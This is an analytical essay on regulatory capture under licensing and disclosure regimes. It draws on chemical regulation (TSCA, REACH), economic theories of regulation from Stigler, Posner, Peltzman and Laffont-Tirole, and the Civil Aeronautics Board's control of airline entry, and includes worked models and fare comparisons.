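# Regulatory Capture Under Licensing and Disclosure Rules for High-Risk Technologies

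## Licences, disclosure rules and what counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own action, consistently steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The concept matters most for technologies that can do serious harm, because governments have good reason to regulate them and firms have good reason to care how. Governments mostly use licensing, disclosure or a mix of the two. Under a licensing regime, an activity or product is unlawful until an authority approves it. Under a disclosure regime, a firm may act without approval but must publish or file specified information. Which regime an established firm can more easily capture depends on what each allows officials to do and on what counts as evidence of capture.

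### One solvent under five regimes

Suppose a small company invents a solvent that strips grease from metal parts. It works better than the solvent two large firms already sell, but nobody yet knows whether breathing its vapour for years damages the liver.

Under a licensing rule, a company that wants to sell a volatile chemical must first apply for approval, pay for tests and persuade an official that the vapour is safe enough. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a study by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues of four ways to regulate artificial intelligence, describes a licence as permission for something that the law otherwise prohibits. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so if studies of the chemical's effects on the liver are inconclusive, approval is refused or delayed. The official may refuse outright, ask for another study, or approve with conditions such as a cap on volume.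 If a drum later leaks and workers fall ill, the official can suspend the licence, but will also have to explain the decision to grant it.

The United States regulates new industrial chemicals in a similar way under its Toxic Substances Control Act. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the maker must send it a notice at least 90 days before production, covering the chemical's structure, intended use, volume, releases, human exposure and any existing test data. The agency must then make one of the five findings listed in *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act*. The company can go ahead freely only if EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. EPA must control the chemical if it finds that the chemical presents such a risk, that it may present one, that there is too little information to judge, or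 that large quantities will reach people or the environment.

The company may not start production until EPA has reached its finding, even if the 90-day limit has passed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that EPA typically met that limit less than 10 percent of the time.

Registration also comes before the sale, but the official has far less to decide. The company files a dossier and may sell once the file is complete. The European Union starts from this model in REACH, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), which heads its general duty to register "No data, no market". According to the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Registration*, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must gather data on its properties and uses, assess the hazards and submit the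 file before selling. At the completeness check, the European Chemicals Agency is not allowed to assess the quality or adequacy of the data. A solvent can therefore reach the market with a weak liver study, though other parts of REACH let authorities evaluate or restrict a substance later.

Whether a company needs permission and whether it must prove safety are separate questions. In 2007 GAO observed that the American Act, as it then stood, required EPA to demonstrate a risk before it could regulate a chemical, while REACH generally made companies responsible for ensuring that their chemicals posed no such risk or that they had identified safe ways to handle them. Under the older American rule, the solvent maker had to give notice and wait, but a lack of evidence about the solvent's effects on the liver worked in the company's favour.

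Under a disclosure rule, a company can sell a solvent without prior approval, provided that it prints the known hazards on the drum or publishes its test results. Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure from registration by who receives the information, which is the public under disclosure and the government under registration. An official can punish a false or missing statement but cannot reject a truthful one because the solvent is dangerous. Factory managers, workers and insurers judge the danger instead. After a leak, the dispute is about whether the label was accurate, and an accurate label may not have mentioned the liver if the company never studied it.

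Incident reporting is a duty, or a protected option, to tell an authority about accidents, failures or near misses after they happen. It does not let officials decide who enters the market, and their power to act on a report, for example by ordering a recall, depends on other laws. If three factories each report trouble with "a degreaser", regulators may not know whether the reports are related. Guha and colleagues argue for registration partly because it lets regulators see when separate reports concern the same product.

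Auditing can accompany any of these regimes. An examiner checks whether the solvent performs as the company claims and whether the company follows the rules. The examiner may be the company's own employee, a customer or an outsider. By the accountants' standard, an outsider is independent only if the company pays them nothing beyond the audit fee. An audit does not affect who can enter the market if its findings are simply filed away, but if the company must pass the audit before it can sell, the auditor is acting as a licensing officer.

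Licensing gives officials the most power over which firms can enter a market. Registration gives them much less, disclosure less still and incident reporting none, while auditing can fall anywhere in this range. A rule's name is a poor guide to how much power it gives. American pesticide "registration" involves a detailed weighing of costs and benefits before approval, so Guha and colleagues treat it as a licence in practice. Cost can also keep firms out when no official has the power to. If a dossier costs the same for a firm that sells two tonnes as for one that sells two thousand, the small firm pays a thousand times as much per tonne. Lawmakers can reduce this burden. REACH's data requirements vary with tonnage, and EPA runs a lighter review for chemicals made in volumes of 10,000 kilograms a year or less.

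### Two forms of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation, in law or in application, from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often apply the word to any regulation they dislike. They distinguish two forms of capture, which push the rules in opposite directions.

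In entry-barrier capture, rules protect established firms by keeping out competitors. The two large solvent makers might lobby for a two-year inhalation study on every new solvent, with existing solvents exempt. If the study adds nothing to safety, its only effect is to give them a rent, meaning profit above what they would earn if competitors could enter freely. Medicine may be a real example, since research that Guha and colleagues cite links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations.

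In corrosive capture, rules or their enforcement become weaker than the public interest requires. Here the same two firms persuade the agency to accept old safety data, or to stop inspecting their plants. Carpenter and Moss point to American mortgage lending, where in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal savings institutions and national banks. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, their conclusion to the same volume, they judge that corrosive pressure is probably much more common today than the other kind. Fewer regulators now oversee a single industry, and health, safety and environmental rules give firms of every kind a reason to want lower costs.

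A licensing office is exposed to both kinds of capture, because incumbents may want it to keep competitors out and to relax the standards they must meet themselves. A disclosure office can't refuse entry, so incumbents would most obviously want vaguer forms or inspectors who never read them. However, forms that are expensive enough to complete will still reduce the number of small competitors.

Either form of capture can be weak or strong, and Moss and Carpenter define the difference algebraically. Let B be the benefit of a rule, K its cost, C the loss that capture causes, and η the net benefit that a rule must reach to be worth having. Capture is strong when B − K − C < η, and otherwise weak. Suppose a rule on solvents has a benefit of 100 and a cost of 60, and η is zero. If capture causes a loss of 25, the public is still 15 better off with the rule, so it makes sense to repair it. If the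 loss is 50, the public is 10 worse off with the rule. Strong entry-barrier capture is then a reason to repeal the rule. Strong corrosive capture is a reason to replace the rule or the agency with something firmer, because repeal would complete the weakening that the industry began.

### Support, gain and influence

Firms often ask for rules that will apply to them. The two solvent makers may back compulsory liver tests because they already run them, or because one poisoning scandal would ruin the market for everyone, and the public may want the tests too. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, proposed licensing for AI at a US Senate hearing in 2023. His proposal was evidence of who wanted a rule, but not of whether the public would be worse off under it.

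An industry's gain from a rule is hardly better evidence of capture. The Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit, wanted scholars to deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss answer with another economist Roger Noll's remark that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. American chemical review shows that an industry can gain from regulation without having sought it. A commentary in Bloomberg Environment argued that EPA's handling of a 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act had held back greener new chemicals and so kept older ones on sale for longer, which should suit the makers of the older ones. Yet The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* reports that the amended law has angered the chemical industry,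 and the agency's slowness explains the longer sales well enough without capture.

Influence is harder to dismiss, since capture cannot happen without it. But officials have to learn about solvents from somebody, and the people who know most about them usually work for solvent makers. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which an industry that has some hope of swaying an official also has more reason to produce useful information, so complete immunity from capture is not generally the best arrangement. This theoretical result does not show how often the information is worth the risk of capture.

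Historians have also re-examined famous cases and found less evidence of capture than they expected. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which later writers attributed to quiet pressure from existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of this, and every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision. Industry did influence the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, but voters and elected legislators had pushed it in the same direction by giving it aims that may have been incompatible. Disappointment also biases judgments of capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, drew on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and found that participants who lost were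 more likely to call the process captured.

### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture.

1. State what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that someone could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted, and meant to act, in ways effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

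Neither a motive nor a prediction is enough to establish capture. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president to leave the new railway commission alone because such bodies come round to the "business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter records what one interested observer expected, and is not evidence that the commission later took that view.

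The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, offers a workable substitute, the aims of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This helps identify an agency that has drifted from its statute, but it works badly when the industry wants a new one. In early 2026 Republican senators released a draft bill to speed up American chemical review. The New Lede reports that one change would replace a requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" with one that it "is not likely to". The National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports that a witness for a chemical industry coalition told senators that EPA was restricting the vast majority of new chemicals, even some that qualified for its own list of safer ingredients.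 Michal Freedhoff, who had run EPA's chemical safety office under President Biden, thought that parts of the draft could help and others could stop the agency from getting data it needed.

The industry's influence is clear here, as is the shift towards its interest. Whether this is corrosive capture depends on whether the present standard is too strict, and the witnesses disagreed about that. The old statute cannot settle the question, so anyone alleging capture needs an independent estimate of the harm that the looser wording would allow.

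Carpenter and Moss accept that the standard will miss some real capture, because it demands proof of intent and firms seldom leave a record of improper influence. Even for the US airline board, which they rate as the American case closest to full proof, there is too little evidence that the airlines caused the shift. They think false accusations of capture are currently more common than missed cases. Where the record shows an advantage for incumbents but not how it came about, it is more careful to report an advantage than to call it capture.

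Four questions gather the evidence that the standard calls for, whatever the industry.

- Who sought the rule? Letters, testimony and early drafts show who asked for it, who fought it, and who changed sides once it was in place.
- Who gained? Prices, profits and market shares matter here, and so does any group that lost. A rule that left incumbents poorer is an unlikely product of capture by them.
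- What happened to entry? Approvals and refusals give only part of the answer, because the small solvent company that reads the application form and gives up never appears in the refusals.
- What happened to safety? The useful comparison is with what would have happened without the rule, which is seldom easy to know. Where the figures come from the firms themselves, a fall in reported leaks may mean fewer leaks or fewer reports.

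## Public-interest and private-interest theories, and why control of entry matters

Economists and lawyers have explained regulation in two main ways. According to public-interest theory, it arises to correct market failures such as pollution, monopoly or hidden danger, while according to private-interest theory, organised groups obtain it for their own gain. Private-interest theory gives a reason to expect more capture under licensing than under disclosure, because a licence lets officials limit the number of competitors. The strength of that reason depends on how much established firms gain from the limit and on who can resist them.

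### Regulation as a remedy for market failure

Public-interest theory goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. A factory that makes solvents and does not pay for the harm its vapour does to neighbours will sell more than if it had to pay. Buyers who cannot tell a safe solvent from a harmful one have no reason to pay extra for the safe one, so nobody may make it. In both cases a rule can leave people better off than the market would.

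Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, argued that supporters of the public-interest theory had long combined it with two assumptions, that markets fail easily and that regulation costs almost nothing. If those assumptions were right, governments would mainly regulate monopolies and industries that create large costs or benefits for outsiders. Posner thought some fifteen years of research had refuted this prediction. For example, American governments controlled prices and entry in trucking, taxis and airlines, where few economists saw any need for it.

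Posner also found no mechanism in public-interest theory to explain why a majority would vote against a policy that benefits 51 percent of voters but harms the other 49 percent far more. He offered two possible explanations. The economist Ronald Coase had suggested to him that people behave more morally as voters than as shoppers, because it is harder to hide from oneself that a vote exploits others. Alternatively, the leaders of two dominant parties may face so little competition that they can impose their own idea of the public interest.

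The economist Andrei Shleifer, with Edward Glaeser and other co-authors, later defended regulation by comparing it with lawsuits. Without a regulator, a worker with liver damage from a solvent must sue. If courts are slow and expensive, a regulator may control business better despite its own faults, and Shleifer argued that this explains why regulation grew during the 20th century. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* replies that both courts and regulators can be biased or subverted, so neither is always better. The outcome depends more on how an institution works, such as whether rival parties can contest its decisions, than on whether it is a court or an agency.

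### Why firms prefer control of entry to cash

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), starts from the power to coerce, which only the state has. He identifies four ways an industry can ask the state to use that power on its behalf.

- Subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, some of it for carrying no mail.
- Control over entry. A permit requirement keeps rivals out more cheaply than anything a firm can do by itself.
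- Control over substitutes and complements. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
- Price-fixing. When firms can easily expand, limiting their number won't keep prices up, so they also want a legal minimum price.

If an industry wins a cash subsidy from the state, the money attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler gave the example of the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He argued that refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that every new refinery would have claimed part of it. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. As evidence he cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted one new major airline since 1938, and an estimate that federal deposit insurers had cut the entry of new banks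 by 60 percent.

Posner replied that the government could pay only the companies that existed on the date of the grant. Airlines had received cash subsidies for years without attracting new competitors. But the Board kept newcomers out during those years, so the airline case also shows how much a subsidy is worth when it comes with control of entry.

### Rent under a licence and under a disclosure duty

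We can use a small model to compare the gains from the two regimes. Suppose a product's price in dollars is 100 minus the total quantity sold. Each unit costs $20 to make, and each firm also pays a fixed cost of $64 to operate. Each firm chooses its output, taking the other firms' output as given. With n firms, each makes 80/(n + 1) units, the price is 20 + 80/(n + 1), and each firm earns (80/(n + 1))² before the fixed cost.

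With free entry, firms keep entering as long as they can cover the $64 cost. The ninth firm just covers it, because with nine firms each earns (80/10)² = $64 before that cost. The price is then $28, and no firm earns a rent.

Now suppose a disclosure rule costs every firm $36. Fixed costs rise to $100, only seven firms can cover them, and the price is $30. There is still no rent. If five established firms are exempt, perhaps because the rule applies only to products launched after a certain date, two newcomers still enter and break even. The price stays at $30, but each exempt firm earns $36. If the state issues four licences instead of imposing the rule, the price rises to $36 and each holder earns 256 − 64 = $192.

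| Rule | Firms | Price | Rent per established firm | Total rent | Loss to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry | 9 | $28 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Disclosure cost of $36 for every firm | 7 | $30 | $0 | $0 | $142 |
| Same cost, five established firms exempt | 7 | $30 | $36 | $180 | $142 |
| Four licences | 4 | $36 | $192 | $768 | $544 |

The losses to buyers leave out whatever good the information or the licensing review does them.

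Under disclosure rules, new firms enter until the last one just covers its costs, so an exempt firm's advantage is only the compliance cost it avoids. Under licensing, nobody can enter in response to high profits, so the rent is limited only by what buyers will pay. A single licence would be worth $1,536.

The cap on rent under disclosure is less reliable when the market has room for only a few firms. Suppose four established firms are exempt from a disclosure rule that would cost a newcomer $114. A fifth firm would earn about $178 before its fixed cost of $64, which would leave slightly too little to cover disclosure, so it would stay out. The four firms would then earn $192 each, as they would with licences. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that any rule that exempts existing firms raises the relative costs of new ones. A disclosure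 rule can therefore protect incumbents as much as a licence does if they are exempt and compliance is expensive enough.

The four licence holders gain $768 and buyers lose $544, so in this example the licences make society as a whole $224 richer. The gain exceeds the loss because five fewer firms have fixed costs to cover. The model explains why firms would want licences, but whether licences harm the public also depends on factors it leaves out, such as safety, innovation and the money firms spend to win licences.

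### Trucks, barbers and embalmers

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking business from railways, mostly on short hauls. He expected stricter limits where railways carried freight short distances, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or where roads were good, because the public would worry less about damage to good roads. Some laws were obviously meant to protect railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

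For the other states he relied on regression, a method that estimates how much one quantity changes with each of several others. Let T be farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, H the average railway haul in miles and R the percentage of state roads with a high-quality surface. His estimates, in thousands of pounds, were:

- limit for four-wheel trucks = 12.28 + 0.0336T + 0.0287H + 0.2641R
- limit for six-wheel trucks = 10.34 + 0.0437T + 0.0788H + 0.2528R

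States where the average railway haul was 100 miles longer had weight limits about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. The three variables explained half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limits and a quarter in the six-wheel limits. Stigler reported that all three were statistically significant, but the road-quality estimate for six-wheel trucks has a t-value of 1.15, well below the usual threshold of about 2.

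Each of these signs also fits a public-interest explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Daniel Carpenter, note that thinly populated states would have had both longer railway hauls and fewer people whom heavy trucks could endanger. In Stigler's own account, the road variable represents a public concern, so his results don't show that railways and farmers alone set the limits.

His test of licensing gave weaker results. For each of eleven occupations, he asked whether states had introduced licensing earlier where the occupation was larger or more concentrated in big cities, and so should have been easier to organise. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all with the sign he expected. The two variables together explained a third of the variation for veterinarians and less than one percent for embalmers. When he pooled the occupations, city concentration clearly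 mattered and size did not. Again, the public-interest theory could explain the pattern, because states may have licensed barbers and doctors first where customers most needed protection.

Posner knew of only three studies that had tested Stigler's theory specifically, rather than the general idea that interest groups matter, and he thought only the truck study clearly supported it. That is a problem for anyone who uses Stigler to argue against licensing in particular, because the weight limits were a standard that applied to every truck, including those exempt from entry controls, and railways could influence them without help from a licensing office.

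### Small groups, votes and respectable allies

Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) to explain why an industry would beat a much larger public. A group that wants a law has to pay for lobbying, but members who pay nothing benefit just as much. This problem is easier to overcome in a small group, where each member has a lot at stake and the others notice who has not paid. In the licensing example, each of the four firms gains $192. If a thousand people buy the product, each loses about 54 cents, too little to justify the time it takes to learn about the rule.

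Large groups can still win favourable rules, as farmers, truckers and barbers have. Posner pointed out that 10,000 firms need to pay only a dollar each to match 10 firms paying $1,000 each. Large groups also have more votes, and their members have more use for government help because they can't easily fix prices among themselves.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the struggle into mathematical form. His regulator wants as much political support as possible. Support, M, falls as the price p rises and increases with the industry's profit π. Profit itself depends on the price and on costs c, so the regulator chooses p to maximise M(p, π) subject to π = f(p, c). At the best price,

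M_π = −M_p / f_p

where each subscript marks the effect of a small change in that variable. M_π is the support that one more dollar of profit brings. The right-hand side is the support that the regulator wins by cutting the price just enough to cost the industry one dollar. If the two sides differ, the regulator can gain by moving the price.

At the monopoly price f_p is zero, so a tiny price cut costs the industry almost nothing. Because the cut still pleases customers, a regulator who cares at all about their support will set a price below the monopoly level. In the market described earlier, leaving aside fixed costs, profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), f_p is 120 − 2p and the monopoly price is $60. Suppose each dollar of profit brings one vote and each dollar off the price brings 40 votes. The condition becomes 1 = 40/(120 − 2p), and the regulator chooses $40, halfway between the monopoly price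 and the unit cost. Even a regulator who keeps newcomers out will therefore usually give the industry less than it wants.

A law's supporters may also have different reasons for wanting it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing expensive rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares such rules to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. Similarly, when worried citizens and the largest firms both support a safety rule, the firms may profit from it even if the citizens are sincere, but that profit doesn't prove that the citizens are wrong about the danger.

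### Capture by concealment

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988 working paper, published in a journal in 1991) described a form of capture that depends on information. Congress wants to pay a regulated firm no more than necessary but does not know whether the firm's costs are high or low. An agency investigates and either learns the truth or finds nothing. It cannot invent evidence, but it can hide evidence by reporting that it found nothing.

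Only a firm with low costs has a reason to interfere with the agency's report to Congress, because if Congress remains ignorant the firm can pass for a high-cost one and keep the difference. Suppose that the difference is worth $32 to the firm. The firm can reward the agency with favours such as future jobs, but these are inefficient, so each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $1.60. The firm can therefore offer the agency at most $20 of benefit. Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency a $20 bonus whenever it delivers evidence of low costs.

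Bonuses cost money, so Congress also makes the secret less valuable to the firm. If the agency reports nothing, Congress gives a firm that appears to have high costs less reason to cut them. A low-cost firm then gains less by pretending its costs are high. This raises the price in those cases and causes some waste. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture can shape the rules even when nobody pays a bribe and an investigator would find no corrupt act.

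They also questioned the idea that opposing groups cancel each other out. In their model, people who live near a polluting plant may want the agency to hide evidence of high costs, because a high-cost firm produces less, and so pollutes less, when the agency reports nothing. Congress responds by narrowing this gap in output. That leaves the residents less to gain from secrecy, but it increases the rent of a low-cost firm because output is now higher when the agency reports nothing. This result assumes that Congress cannot close the plant. Consumers who want more output at a lower price gain no influence through secrecy, because it does not help them.

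If firms reward an agency for hiding information, publishing that information should weaken capture, because the agency can't hide a cost figure or test result that anyone can read. This argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the number of firms in the market, and it applies equally to a licensing agency that must publish its applicants' evidence. But it holds only if the published information includes what the agency would have hidden, and firms that choose their own figures can leave that out.

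### Is licensing more prone to capture?

Carrigan and Coglianese leave open whether some forms of regulation resist industry influence better than others, and whether some are harder to use as a barrier to entry. The argument that licensing is more vulnerable to capture than disclosure has four premises: a licence creates rent, rent pays for lobbying, officials have discretion over who gets a licence, and the people who lose stay unorganised. There is a serious objection to each premise.

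A licence creates rent only if it keeps out firms that would otherwise have entered. If the state licenses every firm that meets a standard, and nine firms can meet it at no extra cost, the model gives the same result as free entry. Licence holders may also compete the rent away. Posner observed that American airlines, which could not compete on price, seemed to have spent much of the extra money on newer planes and more frequent flights. A licence is most likely to create rent when officials fix the number of licences, or when the standard costs newcomers much more than it costs incumbents.

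The premise that rent pays for lobbying is sound as a claim about the size of the stakes, since the four licences are worth more than twice as much as defeating the disclosure rule. But firms also lobby to avoid losses. When the disclosure rule is first introduced, the nine firms in the example face a bill of $36 each, or $324 in total, and would have reason to spend money fighting it. Free riding can also stop people from lobbying even when they have a lot to gain.

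A licensing officer who can refuse an application has more to offer an incumbent than a clerk who checks that a form is complete. Legislatures decide how much discretion officials get, and Lefebvre and Martimort, in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures*, argue that the right amount depends on whether the agency and the interest group share the same information. Discretion also lets officials reject dangerous products. Some decisions that look like capture are sensible. Carrigan and Coglianese give the example of checking new firms more closely than firms with a long record of following the rules. Legislatures can also favour an industry without any official's help, as Texas and Louisiana did with their truck limits.

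Some excluded firms and consumers do organise. Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock licensed veterinarians later, which he took as a sign of resistance from farmers. Posner thought that customers often gained from regulation at the expense of less organised people. An excluded firm also has a reason to fight for entry, since a fifth licence in the example would be worth about $114 to it. But the four incumbents would together lose about $313 if it got in, so they could outspend it. Disclosure relies on buyers to read and use the information, and people who ignore a 54-cent loss may also ignore a safety report.

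The argument is therefore strongest for licences that are limited in number, or much cheaper for incumbents to obtain, in markets where buyers are scattered. Even then, it applies only to entry-barrier capture and gives no reason to expect more corrosive capture (the weakening of rules or their enforcement) under licensing than under disclosure.

### How regulation begins and ends

All of these models explain how an industry benefits from a rule better than they explain why the rule exists. Posner called the economic theory "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". American carmakers were few and had many employees, which should have given them organisation and votes, yet they failed to stop rules on safety and emissions. Defenders of the theory could reply that a few large firms can fix prices privately and so need government less. Posner added that researchers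 had picked industries where capture already looked likely. They had largely ignored the consumer and environmental laws of the period, and industries that had sought protection without getting it.

Coglianese, a law professor who studies regulation, raised a similar problem in ProMarket fifty years after Stigler's article. The idea that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors does not easily explain why the United States repealed so much of it in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications within about a decade. Yandle had suggested a partial explanation in 1983. New technology or a change in costs can make regulation a burden to the firms it once protected. When energy prices rose, truckers lost more money on the roundabout routes and empty return trips that came with regulation.

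Peltzman's own model predicts that regulation will start where the price is already very close to either the monopoly or the competitive level, because a regulator gains most where it can move the price furthest. That would explain why governments regulated both railways and taxis. But Peltzman later concluded in ProMarket that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends. Industries have often, and perhaps mainly, resisted new regulation, including the consumer laws of the early 20th century and the social regulation of the 1970s. He thought the theory does explain the industry's influence once an agency is operating.

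His example came from his time on the staff of President Nixon's economic advisers in 1970–71, when he served on a committee that wanted more competition among railways and trucking firms. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan. The railways and the firms that shipped goods by rail and road stood to gain but did not campaign for it. Gerald Ford, who led the Republican minority in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan died. As president a few years later, Ford wanted a deregulation bill on his desk within 18 months. Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list within five years.

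The truckers' interests had not changed, but inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was paying billions to cover the losses of a bankrupt railway it had taken over. Peltzman concluded that major change can come when the existing rules are no longer politically viable, whether or not the industry wants it, and that the industry will then play a large part in shaping the new rules.

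## Airline entry under the Civil Aeronautics Board, 1938 to 1978

From 1938 to 1978, an American airline needed a federal licence for each route it flew between states. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which issued the licences, never let in a new national carrier. Stigler took that record as evidence that industries seek control of entry. The case allows a better test than most because airlines that flew within a single state were outside the Board's authority, and because Congress later ended the Board's control of entry while leaving safety regulation in place.

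### Proving that a route needed another airline

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 required airlines to hold a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". Airlines that were already flying received certificates for their existing routes. Sixteen of these were "trunk" carriers, which flew the main routes between large cities.

Everyone else had to apply. According to *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, an applicant had to prove that it was "fit, willing and able" to run an airline and obey the rules, and that the public convenience and necessity required the new service. The Board could therefore reject a company with good pilots, new aircraft and plenty of money because it thought the route already had enough airlines.

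This test of need gave existing airlines a reason to attend the hearings. A trunk carrier that wanted to join a route had to show that it would not harm the airline already there (Borenstein and Rose 2007, *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?*). That airline knew the most about its own traffic and had the most to lose. When American Export applied to fly to Europe in 1939, Pan American asked to take part in the case and the Board agreed (*Pan American Airways Co. v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, 2d Cir. 1941).

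Existing airlines also applied for new routes. In the proceeding that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *CAB v. State Airlines, Inc.* (1950), the Board heard 45 route applications from 25 airlines together. It decided which new routes the area should have, then chose the airlines that could best serve them. If an airline did not apply, a rival might win the route.

### Forty years of refusals

Ascik counted 79 applications for trunk certificates since 1950, and the Board granted none of them, though many offered lower fares. Over the Board's life air traffic grew more than 240-fold, while mergers reduced the number of trunk carriers from sixteen to eleven. In 1958, 23 of the 100 busiest routes each had a single airline carrying at least 90 percent of the traffic, and another 57 each had two airlines that together carried that share.

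The Board did admit smaller companies to limited parts of the market. After the Second World War it licensed "local service" airlines, mostly for routes that fed passengers to the trunk carriers, and by 1978 these still had less than a tenth of domestic traffic. It also tolerated charter-style operators, many of them run by former military pilots, on the condition that they did not fly regular schedules. In the 1950s the Board replaced that condition with a monthly limit on round trips between any two cities. In *Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1956), the D.C. Circuit considered a challenge to even this limited permission.

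Some applicants never got a hearing. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, asked to fly coast to coast for $79. *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, a 1976 article by Levine, a former Board attorney, recounts that the Board gave the application low priority because the route already had service. Another rule required the Board to dismiss any application it had not heard within three years, and World's was dismissed. Levine had calculated at the time that the company would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment with its planes only two-thirds to three-quarters full. By 1976 World was asking again, at $89, when the ordinary fare was $174.

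### The same journey without the Board

The Board controlled air travel between states but not within them, so Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas needed no certificate from it. They flew some of the same routes as the trunk carriers, often in the same kinds of aircraft. Levine reported the fares for January 1976. *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977), a debate among a senator, three airline presidents and a former chairman of the Board, adds a pair from Florida.

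| Route | Fare set by the Board | Fare inside the state |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | $44 | $22.50 |
| Dallas–San Antonio | $37 | $25, or $15 on nights and weekends |
| Miami–Orlando | $36 | $18 |

In the Californian case, a traveller who bought the ticket outside the state could pay the higher fare for the same flight. Distance and airports can't explain that difference.

Earlier studies compared Californian routes with similar ones on the East Coast. In 1965 Levine found that Pacific Southwest charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, while the cheapest fare from Boston to Washington, a route 59 miles longer, was $24.65. The economist William Jordan made a fuller comparison and concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Board, according to Reason's *Trends* (1973).

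Opponents of reform reasonably objected that the state airlines' fares might be a poor guide to fares across a national network. Ascik reports their argument that these airlines flew short, busy routes, had no duty to serve small towns and seldom had to pay for crews to stay overnight.

Keeler (1972), in *Airline Regulation and Market Performance*, estimated the fare that would just cover the cost of a given route, including a normal return on capital. He started from the trunk carriers' actual costs and adjusted them for the way Pacific Southwest operated. The model predicted the Californian fares to within about 3 percent. On 30 major interstate routes, it put the Board's 1968 fares between 20 and nearly 100 percent above cost, and the gap generally widened with distance.

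GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), written at the Senate's request, checked Keeler's method, changed some of his statistics and extended his estimate of fares without regulation to the whole country. Actual fares from 1969 to 1974 exceeded the estimated fares by 22 to 52 percent on average, depending on the year, which cost passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO warned that these figures show only the rough size of the possible saving, and that without regulation passengers would have had fuller planes and perhaps fewer flights.

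The objection about short, busy routes is still partly valid, because Keeler and GAO both assumed that other airlines could copy Pacific Southwest's habits. They clearly could copy some of them. Kennedy said in the debate that Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60 percent of them, while American Airlines put in 121 and filled 55 percent. Pacific Southwest therefore carried about 95 passengers per flight and American about 67. If a flight costs the same either way, Pacific Southwest's cost per passenger is about 30 percent lower, and airlines can add seats on routes of any length.

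California also regulated its airlines to some extent. The state's utilities commission had power over fares throughout the period and gained control of entry in September 1965, according to La Mond's *An Evaluation of Intrastate Airline Regulation in California* (1976). Comparisons from before that date are therefore less affected by state regulation than those using 1976 fares, but both support the same conclusion.

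### Where the extra money went

Airlines earned little despite high fares. Ascik put their profit margins at 3 to 4 percent, the lowest return on investment among the country's top thirty industries. The Board set fares and decided how many airlines could fly a route, but it could not legally limit the number of flights. Since airlines could not undercut each other, they competed by adding departures.

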